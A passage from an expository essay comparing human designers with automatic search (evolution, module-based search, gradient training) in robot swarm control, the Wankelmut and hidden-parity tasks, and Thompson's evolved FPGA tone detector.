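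People had four hours per task. Each automatic method had 200,000 simulations per task, or 278 days of simulated swarm time, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores (roughly 930 core-hours). A person watching at normal speed could see only 120 trials in four hours, although the simulator can run faster. But a person could see what the robots were doing wrong, while the automatic methods kept only the score from each trial. Nobody could test a controller on the physical robots during design or change it afterwards.

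### Restriction helped the human designers

Francesca and colleagues ran each finished controller ten times in simulation and ten times on the robots. The table shows the outcome for each task.

| Task | Ranking on the physical robots | Loss between simulation and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter | Module users and Vanilla ahead of free programmers and EvoStick | Large for EvoStick, much smaller for free programmers |
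| Spread out as a connected network | Module users and EvoStick ahead of Vanilla, free programmers last | Clear for Vanilla and free programmers |
| Cover the arena but avoid black areas | All four within a few centimetres | Small for all |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick well behind, the other three similar | Large for EvoStick |
| Gather on a black circle, with a light as a guide | Vanilla slightly ahead of both human methods, and well ahead of EvoStick | Largest for EvoStick, then free programmers |

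In the task with the square and the circle, four of EvoStick's ten runs on the robots failed completely because one of the two targets ended up with no robots on it. When Francesca and colleagues ranked all the robot runs together, the module users came first and Vanilla second, with the free programmers and EvoStick significantly behind both.

The students had expected to do best when they could program freely. Their free programs scored well in simulation but lost much of that performance on the robots. The modules improved human designs by helping them transfer from simulation to the robots.

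The evidence for this is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Each method produced only one controller per task, so the ten runs measure how much that controller's results varied by chance, not how much designers differ. The students also always programmed freely on the first day and used the modules on the second, so they had more practice when they used the modules. But it isn't obvious that a day's practice in the simulator would help them write controllers that still worked on physical robots, where the free programs did badly.

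Vanilla beat EvoStick even though Vanilla searches by random guessing and EvoStick by evolution. To check whether the search algorithm was responsible, Francesca (2017) tuned EvoStick's network with Vanilla's algorithm. On two earlier tasks, the combination did no better than EvoStick in simulation or on the robots, so Vanilla's advantage came from its modules. As in the one-pole task, guessing works well when good controllers are common among the candidates, and here people had chosen the candidates to make good ones common.

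### A better search over the same modules

Vanilla performed worse than people using the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues attributed the gap to its search algorithm. They replaced it with Iterated F-Race, which repeats the race several times and samples each new set of candidates near the survivors of the previous race. The resulting method, Chocolate, used the same modules, simulator and budget of 200,000 simulations.

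Chocolate came first overall, significantly ahead of both Vanilla and the module users. It significantly beat the module users on the shelter and black circle tasks, with no significant difference on the other three. Chocolate never competed directly with the free programmers, but the module users had already clearly beaten them.

Francesca and colleagues built Chocolate after seeing the first results and tested it on the same five tasks. They changed only the algorithm and used its default settings, which left little room to fit the method to the tasks, but the human designers got no second attempt. All five students belonged to the same laboratory and were co-authors of the study. Francesca and colleagues say the result therefore doesn't extend to swarm experts in general.

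The new round of tests also showed that the measured reality gap can change even for the same controller. The team retested the old controllers because the robots, batteries and lights had worn, the robots' firmware had been updated, and the arena had moved. Vanilla's shelter controller had lost little performance when moved from simulation to the robots in the first round, but in the second it did significantly worse on the robots than in simulation.

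### The uncounted cost of the modules

Chocolate needs no human work on a new task once someone has defined how to score it, but people had to write its modules. All the moving behaviours include obstacle avoidance, for example, so neither Chocolate nor the people who designed with the modules had to work it out. The comparison counts four hours for each human design but no time for writing the modules. In a doctoral thesis, Hasselmann notes that creating modules takes expertise in swarm robotics, which makes modular methods harder to set up than evolved networks.

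This matters less the more often people reuse the modules. If the twelve modules had taken 200 hours to write, that would add 40 hours per task over five tasks, ten times what a human designer got, but 24 minutes per task over 500. The results for these five tasks suggest that the modules are fairly general, since they were finished before anyone invented the tasks.

The people who had to use the modules started with exactly the same modules as Chocolate, so comparing their results with Chocolate's is a fair test of people against search. Comparing Chocolate with the programmers who didn't have to use the modules would also test the work of the people who wrote them.

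### Nine evolved networks and a random walk

EvoStick is simple, and a better evolutionary algorithm might have done better. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, using nine evolutionary methods. These included EvoStick; CMA-ES and NEAT, which appear in the pole-balancing table; and xNES, a close relative of CMA-ES. Some evolved networks with a hidden layer, and others could change the network's wiring. The comparison also included Chocolate and a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

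The five missions again used 20 e-pucks. Each method designed ten controllers for each mission, with 200,000 simulations per controller, so the evolved networks alone took 90 million simulations. Ten controllers per mission are a much better basis for judging a method than the single controller in the earlier experiment.

In simulation, every evolutionary method clearly beat the random walk, and some matched or beat Chocolate. On the robots, the evolutionary methods' scores fell to at most slightly above the random walk's, and the differences between these methods disappeared. Chocolate's score fell much less and was significantly higher than those of all nine. The random walk scored about the same in both settings.

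CMA-ES had done far better than random guessing at balancing two poles, but in the robot swarm its better search gave no practical advantage over EvoStick, because search was no longer the main difficulty.

Hasselmann and colleagues traced part of the performance loss to friction. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Real robots also differ slightly from one another, which disrupted the orderly circling seen in simulation. But the random walk's performance barely dropped, even though its robots met the same walls. The simulator was accurate enough for the random walk, which nobody had tuned in it, but much less accurate for controllers that evolution had selected for their simulated scores.

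### Why selection makes the loss larger

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller's simulated score is its real score plus an error made by the simulator. Across the candidates, let the real scores have standard deviation τ and the errors standard deviation σ, and let both be normally distributed and independent. If a search picks a controller whose simulated score is s above the average candidate, its expected real advantage is:

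s × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A controller selected for its simulated score loses half of its simulated advantage on the robots if the errors vary as much as the real scores, and 90% if the errors vary three times as much. Controllers that weren't selected this way don't have this loss.

In this model, a restricted set of candidates transfers better if its members all have similar errors, which makes σ small. Modules could do this by fixing how the robot responds to its sensors from moment to moment, so that the search can't find a response that works only in the simulator. But the restriction also rules out some good controllers. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. A flexible method can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. Modules don't always do better, since EvoStick tied for the lead in the connected-network task.

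Ligot tested the same explanation by evaluating controllers in a second simulator that differed from the one used for design. These tests predicted performance on physical robots better than the usual practice did. They also support treating the reality gap as a failure to generalise, in which controllers fit the design simulator too closely to work as well elsewhere.

Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that work on evolved swarm networks should concentrate on making them transfer from simulation to real robots. They suggest methods such as early stopping, which ends the search before it adapts too closely to the simulator. Their result applies to evolutionary methods used without adjustment for the mission. For instance, they took one of their settings for NEAT from the two-pole problem. Researchers often adjust a search and restart it until they like the result, which *Recent trends in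 robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* classes as semi-automatic design. This approach can handle harder missions, but its results depend on the designer's skill, so the adjustments have to count as design effort.

### Ten designers and artificial pheromones

In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) again compared people with module search, this time with more designers. Their e-pucks could shine ultraviolet light on a coated floor, turning it magenta. The colour faded over about 50 seconds, like the scent trails of ants. Ten people, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, each designed a controller for all four missions from a new set of modules, with four hours per mission. The Habanero search used the same modules and Chocolate's algorithm, with 100,000 simulations per controller. EvoPheromone,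 a version of EvoStick, evolved a network with 427 weights.

In simulation, Habanero and the human designers performed about equally well on all four missions. On eight physical robots, Habanero ranked first overall, winning three missions and tying the fourth. The human designers came second and EvoPheromone third.

This counts against the idea that restriction alone explains transfer, since the human designers worked under the same restriction. Habanero had also tested far more candidates than they could, and under the simple model a more extensive search should have lost more performance in transfer. In the gathering mission, the human designs laid trails continuously and the real robots got trapped in separate patches of their own pheromone, while Habanero's robots marked only isolated spots. Salman and colleagues say that their experiment can't explain why the two sets of designs differed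 in performance.

The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain transfer either. Habanero had 105, twice as many as the original EvoStick, which transferred badly. What the parameters control seems to matter more than their number.

### Gradient training enters the comparison

Recent swarm studies often combine methods of designing controllers. *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (2025) bases reinforcement learning on a hand-written finite-state machine modelled on army ants. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trained a network to steer a single robot by camera, then used evolution strategies to adapt it to a swarm. Their swarms tuned with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new candidates around the best ones, visited 36.2% more regions than those tuned with CMA-ES.

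That experiment used only simulation, so the difference may not hold on physical robots. Díez and Aznar cite the 2021 comparison as confirmation that CMA-ES is effective for swarms, but in that comparison CMA-ES's lead over a random walk nearly disappeared on physical robots.

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained one network to control a swarm and a second to distinguish the swarm's behaviour from demonstrations. They rewarded the controller when the second network mistook its behaviour for a demonstration. Some demonstrations came from a person directing the simulated swarm, and some came from a controller trained with PPO. The learned controllers performed about as well on three physical TurtleBot 4 robots as in simulation, even though their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and therefore thousands of weights.

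A flexible network can therefore transfer, at least on easy missions. Three of the six missions only required the robots to stand still, drive at full speed or hold a set speed. Three robots get in each other's way much less than 20 do. A protective program also took over whenever a collision threatened, which removed one of the main causes of trouble in the 2021 experiment. The human demonstrations again relied on ready-made behaviours, such as stopping, wandering at random and moving to a chosen point. None of these studies tests evolution, reinforcement learning and human designers on the same task with the same physical robots.

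### Consequences for the three inferences

The results support the ceiling inference, but only for information about the physical robots, which is easy to overlook as an input and was scarcer than scores. A search that runs only in simulation can't learn about friction that the simulator leaves out, however many trials it gets, and nine evolutionary methods ended up at about the same low level. Chocolate did better with the same simulator because people who knew the robots had written its modules. One score per simulation can be enough feedback to beat a person who watches the robots. Chocolate did so with the same number of simulations as Vanilla, which lost.

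The results give little support to the difficulty inference. Every task had the same budget, so we can't tell from the effort spent which was hardest. The scores don't give a single order of difficulty either, because spreading out as a network was one of EvoStick's best tasks and one of Vanilla's worst, while the task with the square and the circle was one of Vanilla's best and one of EvoStick's worst.

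The source inference fails if it rules out an ability merely because nobody designed it. No module in the pheromone experiment contained a memory, and a single robot had almost none. In one mission, coloured lights marked two regions and went out about halfway through. Habanero's robots marked the better region with pheromone and stayed near it in the dark, so the floor served as the swarm's memory. The full inference also requires that nobody selected for the ability, so it does not apply here, because the score rewarded robots for staying in the right place after the lights went out.

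Selecting for an ability doesn't guarantee that the robots will acquire it, though. In another mission, the robots had to keep moving until a blue light came on and then stop. The light always came on between 70 and 90 seconds into the trial, and EvoPheromone's networks learned this timing rather than how to respond properly to the light. The robots drifted towards the walls and stopped there at about the right time, which earned good scores in some runs.

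## Two tasks that are easy to program and hard to search for

Nobody knew in advance how to write the best controller for the robot swarms. A programmer can fully solve two simpler tasks in a few lines of code, yet large classes of automatic search fail on them. In the Wankelmut task, an agent has to alternate between two opposite behaviours, and the evidence that this is hard for automatic search comes from failed experiments. In the hidden parity task, a learner has to work out which bits of a string determine its label, and theorists have proved limits on what some methods can do.

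### Uphill, downhill and uphill again

Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, looked for the simplest task that defeats ordinary evolutionary search. They named it Wankelmut, a German word for constantly changing one's mind. An agent moves along a single row of cells. Each cell has a quality, which rises in an S-shaped curve from about −1 at one end to about 1 at the other. At every step the agent reads the quality of the cells to its left and right and moves by at most one cell. It has to move toward higher quality until it reaches 0.95, then toward lower quality until it reaches −0.95, and keep repeating this, so that it patrols roughly the middle 70% of the row.

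This program does it:

```
state = 1                       (1 means uphill, -1 means downhill)
at every step:
    if left * state > right * state: move left
    otherwise: move right
    if state * (left + right) / 2 > 0.95: state = -state
```

The variable `state` is one bit of memory. The agent needs it because the readings in the middle of the row are the same on the way up as on the way down. (The program printed in 2016 also multiplies the motor command by `state`. The two multiplications cancel, so anyone who copied it literally would get an agent that only ever walks uphill. The team's simulations must have used a working version, since it set the top score for their comparisons.)

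### Evolution from random networks

Schmickl and colleagues tried to evolve this behaviour in two types of network with 11 neurons each. One was a layered network with 41 adjustable weights and feedback connections in the middle layer that could store the bit of memory. The other was a continuous-time recurrent network, in which any neuron can influence any other and activity changes gradually. It had 121 weights and 22 other parameters. Each run evolved 150 networks for 300 generations, or 45,000 candidates, and the team did 30 runs per setting.

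At first, uphill was always on the same side. Evolution quickly found networks with very high scores, but they had mostly memorised a back-and-forth path and failed when the team flipped the row. From then on, each network had one trial in each direction, and the worse of the two results was its score. The team tried four scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Layered network | Continuous-time network | Layered network, starting from hand-set weights |
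|---|---|---|---|
| One point per correct switch | No lasting patrol | No lasting patrol | Near-optimal patrol |
| Quality × state, added up over all steps | Waits just short of the threshold | The same, less effectively | Waits instead of patrolling |
| Switches, plus a little for the final position | Switches once, never back | Zigzags without reacting to the slope | Near-optimal patrol |
| Switches, plus a little for position at every step | Switches once, never back | Zigzags without reacting to the slope | Near-optimal patrol |

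No network that began with random weights learned the task. The best layered networks started in the right direction whichever way the slope ran and turned round at the top, but never turned round again at the bottom.

The rule that summed quality × state could not have worked. An agent that has just turned round at the top is in its downhill state at a quality of 0.95, so it loses 0.95 points per step at first. It regains these points in the lower half of the row, so a full crossing earns about nothing. An agent that stops just below the upper threshold never changes state and earns almost 0.95 points per step. Evolution found this exploit, and both network types used it to outscore the hand-written program. Their scores reflect a flaw in the rule, so only results under the other three rules can show whether evolution can find the patrol.

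Schmickl and colleagues explain the remaining failures as a chicken-and-egg problem. A network that can only walk uphill reaches the upper threshold and earns one point. Adding only a switch or only a downhill walk doesn't raise its score, because each is useless without the other. If a mutation turns the uphill walk into a downhill walk, the network loses the point it had. The search therefore has to find both parts by luck before selection can favour either.

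The networks could do the task. The team set the weights of a layered network by hand so that one part finds the uphill direction, one stores the state, and a third reverses the direction when the state is downhill. This network patrolled the row but turned round late in one of the two directions. The team then evolved the network from these weights, with all 41 free to change, and this nearly removed the delay under three of the four rules. These runs lasted 1,000 generations, compared with 300 for the runs from random weights, so the comparison is a little unfair. The journal version, *Wankelmut* (2021), calls the best evolved network optimal in one passage but says in another that it became optimal only after more tuning by hand.

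### Whether a search needs modules

Schmickl and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, that any evolutionary method will fail at the task unless it favours modules, meaning separate parts for separate functions, and protects the parts that already work. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of them used a method that favours modules, although the paper lists several. A reviewer of *Wankelmut* raised this objection and also doubted that the searches failed for lack of prior information, since the evolved networks had the same structure as the hand-made ones.

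Evolution has produced a similar switch in networks without any prescribed modules. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved agents to find food on a 30-by-30 grid. The food lay in one corner, and 250 items of poison were scattered across the whole grid. An agent could sense only its own cell and the three ahead, and it could tell food from poison only when standing on the item. Always walking in straight lines yielded almost nothing, and so did inspecting every nearby item. Successful agents explored in straight lines until they ate something, then searched the surrounding area closely for about five steps on average, and went back to exploring if they found no more food.

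In each successful network, a single neuron controlled the switch between exploring and searching closely. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held that neuron on, the agent explored regardless of where it was, and when they held it off, the agent searched closely. The evolved agents scored far higher than the best memoryless program the team could write for the same sensors.

This search evaluated 100 agents per generation for 10,000 to 30,000 generations, or 20 to 70 times as many candidates as a Wankelmut run. A solution was also easier to find, because the two behaviours are not opposites and even a switch that works badly brings in some extra food, so selection has something to improve. The result therefore shows that evolution can produce a switch without help, but it leaves open whether the same method would solve Wankelmut.

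The wheeled robot that evolved to return to its charger also alternated between tasks. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) reports that the network set the robot's route according to its location and remaining energy. This task is easier than Wankelmut in one respect, because the battery level shows which behaviour is due and the network doesn't have to remember it.

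The team had also speculated that learning the second walk destroys the connections that produce the first. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, found that this need not happen. They evolved a network to balance a pole and also to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines. Networks evolved for one task did little or no better than random networks at the other. But a network evolved for both, with only two neurons between its sensors and motors, scored 95.4% for balancing and 95.8% for catching. Either task alone also required at least two neurons, so the network had no room for separate modules. The experimenters reset it between trials, though, so it never had to change tasks during a run.

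There seems to be no published attempt at Wankelmut by another group. Schmickl and colleagues thought that genetic programming or an exhaustive search should be able to find such a simple program. But they also expected that slightly more complex controllers would overwhelm an exhaustive search, and that genetic programming would get stuck in the same dead ends as their networks. They tested neither method. By a rough count, blind search could probably find the short program. Suppose each candidate is a table with one bit of memory and two inputs, which are the direction of the higher neighbouring cell and whether the agent is in the top zone, the bottom zone or between them. Together with the memory bit, these inputs make 12 possible situations. For each one, the table gives a direction and a new value for the memory, so there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible tables. At least 16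 of them patrol correctly, because the direction doesn't matter at the moment of switching. Blind guessing would therefore find a working table after about a million tries, fewer than the 1.35 million networks that the team evolved in each setting.

The table has no modules, but it contains human knowledge because people chose the zones and the comparison between neighbours, just as people chose the ready-made behaviours for the swarms.

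### A billion subsets and forty examples

The central decision in Wankelmut is a small case of a much harder problem. Between the two thresholds, the agent should move left if either the left cell is higher or the agent is in its downhill state, but not both. An agent that can check only one of these conditions does no better than chance.

Hidden parity extends this to more bits. Somebody secretly chooses a subset of the positions in an n-bit string. The label of a string is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings.

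With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, a little over a billion. Each random example rules out, on average, half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 2³⁰/2⁴⁰, or about 0.001, so almost certainly only the right one is left.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds that answer directly. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if not. Every example is then an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose that 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0:

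s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of positions 1 and 3. The number of elementary steps grows with the cube of the number of bits, so 30 bits take about 27,000 steps.

A search that scores subsets by how many labels they predict correctly gets no guidance from the score, because every wrong subset scores 50%, whether it is wrong about one position or all 30. A wrong subset gives the wrong label whenever the positions where it differs from the correct subset contain an odd number of ones, which happens for exactly half of all strings. The no-free-lunch theorem applies exactly to this search, and any method needs about 537 million tries on average. Applying the difficulty inference to this number would lead to the wrong conclusion that parity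 is a hard problem, because the number only reflects how little the score reveals.

However, elimination depends on correct labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 30 randomly chosen examples all have correct labels only about 4% of the time. A patient user with a 30-bit problem can keep trying new sets of examples, but for 300 bits, which take 300 examples, the chance falls to about 2 in 100 trillion.

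### Learning from averages

Many learning methods use examples only through averages, and theorists can prove why these methods fail at parity. In statistical-query learning, the learner chooses a question about an example and its label, and receives the average answer over all examples, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It never sees an individual example. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) describes the source of these averages as a middleman between the learner and the data.

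To see the limit, write the label y as 1 or −1. Any question with answers between −1 and 1 then has the form a(x) + b(x)y, where x is the string. The first term doesn't involve the label, so only the average of b(x)y carries information about the hidden subset. Let χ_S(x) be the label that subset S would give to x, and let E stand for the average over all strings. Because different subsets agree on exactly half of the strings, their labels are uncorrelated, and it follows that:

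Σ_S (E[b(x)χ_S(x)])² = E[b(x)²] ≤ 1

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets, so at most 1/τ² subsets can produce a correlation larger than τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, which means that each question answered with zero rules out at most 1/τ² subsets.

At a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 subsets per question, so 30 bits can require about 107,000 questions. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples. If every answer uses new examples, the learner needs about a billion in total, while elimination needs 40. For 100 bits at the same tolerance, the number of questions rises to about 10²⁶.

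Ordinary gradient training runs into the same limit. Let f(x) be the network's output and w one of its weights. If the error is ½E[(y − f(x))²], its derivative is:

E[f(x) ∂f/∂w] − E[y ∂f/∂w]

The labels appear only in the second term, which is another average of the form E[b(x)y]. By the sum above, its typical size over all possible hidden subsets is 1/√(2ⁿ) times the typical size of ∂f/∂w. For 30 bits, that is 1 part in 32,768, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset produced the labels. Random variation in an average over B examples is about 1 part in √B, which is larger than this difference until B reaches about a billion.

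*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of this limit for training on a finite set of examples. The result covers any method that makes a moderate number of gradient calculations with tiny errors, when the hidden subset contains a fixed share of the bits. The paper also corrects the usual statement of an earlier theorem. That theorem holds only for certain errors chosen to mislead the learner, so ordinary rounding errors may do less harm.

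Parities over small subsets are much easier to learn. If the learner knows that exactly three of 30 bits matter, there are only 4,060 candidates. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that gradient training learns parities "near the computational limit". The proofs therefore don't explain why evolution failed at Wankelmut, where the decision depends on only two bits.

### Valiant's theory of evolvability

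The computer scientist Leslie Valiant applied this kind of analysis to biological evolution in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2009. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out the theory. An evolutionary algorithm consists of a set of functions that an organism could compute and a mutation procedure that randomly produces variants of the current function. An ideal function gives the best response to every situation, and a variant's performance is its average agreement with the ideal. Selection favours variants that perform noticeably better than the current function or, if there are none, those that perform about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if such an algorithm can get close to any ideal function in the class without the number of generations, variants and trials growing exponentially.

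Performance is an average, so a learner with statistical queries can ask for the performance of every variant and simulate evolution. Every evolvable function can therefore be learned with statistical queries, which means that hidden parity isn't evolvable, because statistical queries can't learn it.

Vitaly Feldman made this result exact in 2008. He considered learners whose only information about the labels is how well they correlate with functions the learner chooses. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states his theorem that such a learner can learn anything evolvable, and that for every such learner A there is an evolutionary algorithm N(A) that evolves the same functions. N(A) is built around A, so its mutations already contain a learning method that somebody designed. The theorem does not guarantee that the small random weight changes in the Wankelmut experiments can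 evolve those functions.

The limit also applies only to methods that must work for any hidden subset. An engineer who knows the subset can build a 30-bit parity circuit from at most 29 two-input gates.

### Two ways around the limit

Parity is the strongest support for the ceiling inference, because the limit on information per query has been proven. But the proof assumes that the learner gets only imprecise averages and that the labels contain only the final answer. Changing either assumption can remove the limit.

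Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, changed the first. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, can update the weights after each example. The gradient from one example isn't an average, and with enough precision the network can recover the example's label from it. Their earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), had warned that nearly identical average gradients don't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. The 2020 paper showed that a network with carefully chosen starting weights can imitate any efficient learning algorithm while it trains, so it could carry out Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset, so the network learns the answer from the examples.

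However, somebody has to design those weights, which amount to a program. Abbe and Sandon accept that there may be no practical reason to run a learning algorithm this way. But their result shows that any proof of a limit on "neural networks trained by gradients" must also restrict the starting weights, the precision or the number of examples in each update.

Kim and Suzuki changed the second assumption by adding labels for intermediate steps. If eight bits matter, the network first computes the parity of four pairs, then combines the results into two groups of four, and finally into one group of eight. To find each pair in the first step, the network only has to search the 435 pairs that 30 bits can form, and the right pair gives a strong signal. Kim and Suzuki proved that a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn any such parity in a single gradient update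 if it receives the correct intermediate results during training. If it has to build on its own intermediate results, the number of updates it needs grows only logarithmically, provided that additional data let it check each step.

People supplied much of the solution here too. Kim and Suzuki built the parity of two bits into a fixed part of the network, so training only had to learn which positions to combine. The intermediate labels also reveal which bits belong together, and writing them requires already knowing the hidden subset, while Gaussian elimination does not.

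## Circuits and control laws found by evolution

A programmer can write down the answers to Wankelmut and parity before any search begins. Two research projects that began in the 1990s instead used evolution for engineering design problems whose solutions the experimenters did not specify in advance. One produced an electronic circuit that distinguishes two tones, and the other produced control laws for industrial plants, some of which were patented. Researchers on both projects recorded the search effort in detail, but much less of the human work behind it.

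### A tone detector without a clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many identical logic cells. Bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from, so a computer can turn the chip into a different circuit by writing new bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the cells and described each candidate circuit with 1,800 bits.

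The circuit received a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. It is a signal processor, not strictly a controller, because its output never affects its input. Thompson had come to the problem from robotics, though, and *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* proposes the same technique for controlling mobile robots.

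Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock would have made the task trivial, since the circuit could have counted ticks during each wave. Many people thought the task was impossible under these constraints, because a cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds and the waves last about 100,000 times as long.

The search started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each candidate ran on the real chip for five seconds, with five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents chosen by rank, and made an average of 2.7 random bit changes to each offspring. The whole run of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 evaluations, took two to three weeks.

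### The work that went into the score

Thompson was busy with a different project during those weeks and wrote that the experiment "consumed no human time", which is true only of the run itself. Earlier experiments had failed with a score that registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 1 and a 0. Thompson stressed that a score has to reward very small improvements.

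The score that worked measured voltage instead. Let iₜ be the output voltage added up over burst t. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

|k₁ Σ iₜ − k₂ Σ iₜ|

The first sum runs over the 1 kHz bursts and the second over the 10 kHz bursts. With the obvious choice, k₁ = k₂, the search got stuck on useless circuits that copied the input straight to the output. The measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so these circuits earned a small score. Thompson measured the difference and made k₂ about 0.7% larger than k₁, which reduced their score to zero and allowed the search to succeed. The experiment also needed custom electronics and some trial and error with the mutation rate, and all of this counts as design effort.

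### From a constant voltage to a clean signal

The best circuit in the first population held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and its score came from noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied the input. By generation 1,100 it kept the output almost steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 this pattern had gone, and the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the two output levels had swapped, which did not lower the score because it did not depend on the sign of the difference between them. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

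A complete ranking of 50 candidates provides at most 214 bits of information, so nine generations could in principle have set all 1,800 configuration bits. The run needed about 4,100 generations, so the limit on bits per selection does not explain why it took that long.

### Cells with no path to the output

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. It behaves digitally only if the designer follows certain rules. Thompson imposed none of them, so the search could use anything the transistors did.

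To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first removed those with no path to the output, which left about half. A program then fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, and kept them fixed if the score did not fall. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no path to the output. Fixing one such cell severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

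In a later physical analysis, Thompson and a colleague found that the unconnected cells lay on or next to the path of signals whose timing was critical. Changing the delays on that path in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The core of the mechanism remained unexplained. The circuit responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, and it distinguishes the tones within 0.2 microseconds after the input drops. But all its internal loops stop changing at the start of the pulse, so nothing in the circuit appears to measure the time. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

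The circuit also gained abilities nobody had selected for. It responds correctly to a single pulse, although evolution had tested it only on continuous tones. It also sorts other frequencies, giving a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. As with the longer pole, both abilities share a mechanism with the one the score rewarded, so the source inference would wrongly rule them out.

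### Heat, cold and other chips

During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. Temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed, so performance declined gradually outside the range.

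Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds per trial, restored perfect behaviour. The trials ran on real hardware, so no simulator could cause a reality gap, but the circuit still fitted the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved. Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, which is the same idea as domain randomisation.

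Thompson also thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. The experiment did not test a human designer working with the same 100 cells.

Few people could repeat the work, because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and later models had secret configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter returned to it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), after other engineers had decoded the format of a cheap modern chip. They evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third gave a completely different frequency. They also built an oscillator by hand, again without a clock, and it ran on all four chips at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. It was a much simpler circuit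 than the evolved one, a single chain of cells, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful version of the tone detector on a modern chip, with a set-up that tries over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier ones. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser replication that used tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz and replaced the logic cells with a physical material. Some attempts failed and at least one succeeded. This replication used the share of measurements on the correct side of a voltage threshold as its score, so a threshold score can work in a different set-up even though Thompson's had failed.

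### Control diagrams as program trees

Unlike Thompson, the computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues restricted evolution to standard engineering parts and tested its designs in a simulator. They used genetic programming, in which each candidate is a tree of operations.

Engineers draw a controller as a diagram of blocks, each of which does something to a signal, such as multiplying it by a constant or integrating it over time. Keane, Yu and Koza (2000), in *Automatic Synthesis of Both the Topology and Tuning of a Common Parameterized Controller*, explain how to turn such a diagram into a tree. The blocks become the branching points, and the incoming signals and numerical constants become the leaves. One of their examples is a PID controller, which they write in a form equivalent to this:

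```
e = subtract(reference, plant_output)
output = add(gain(214, e),
             integrate(gain(1000, e)),
             differentiate(gain(15.5, e)))
```

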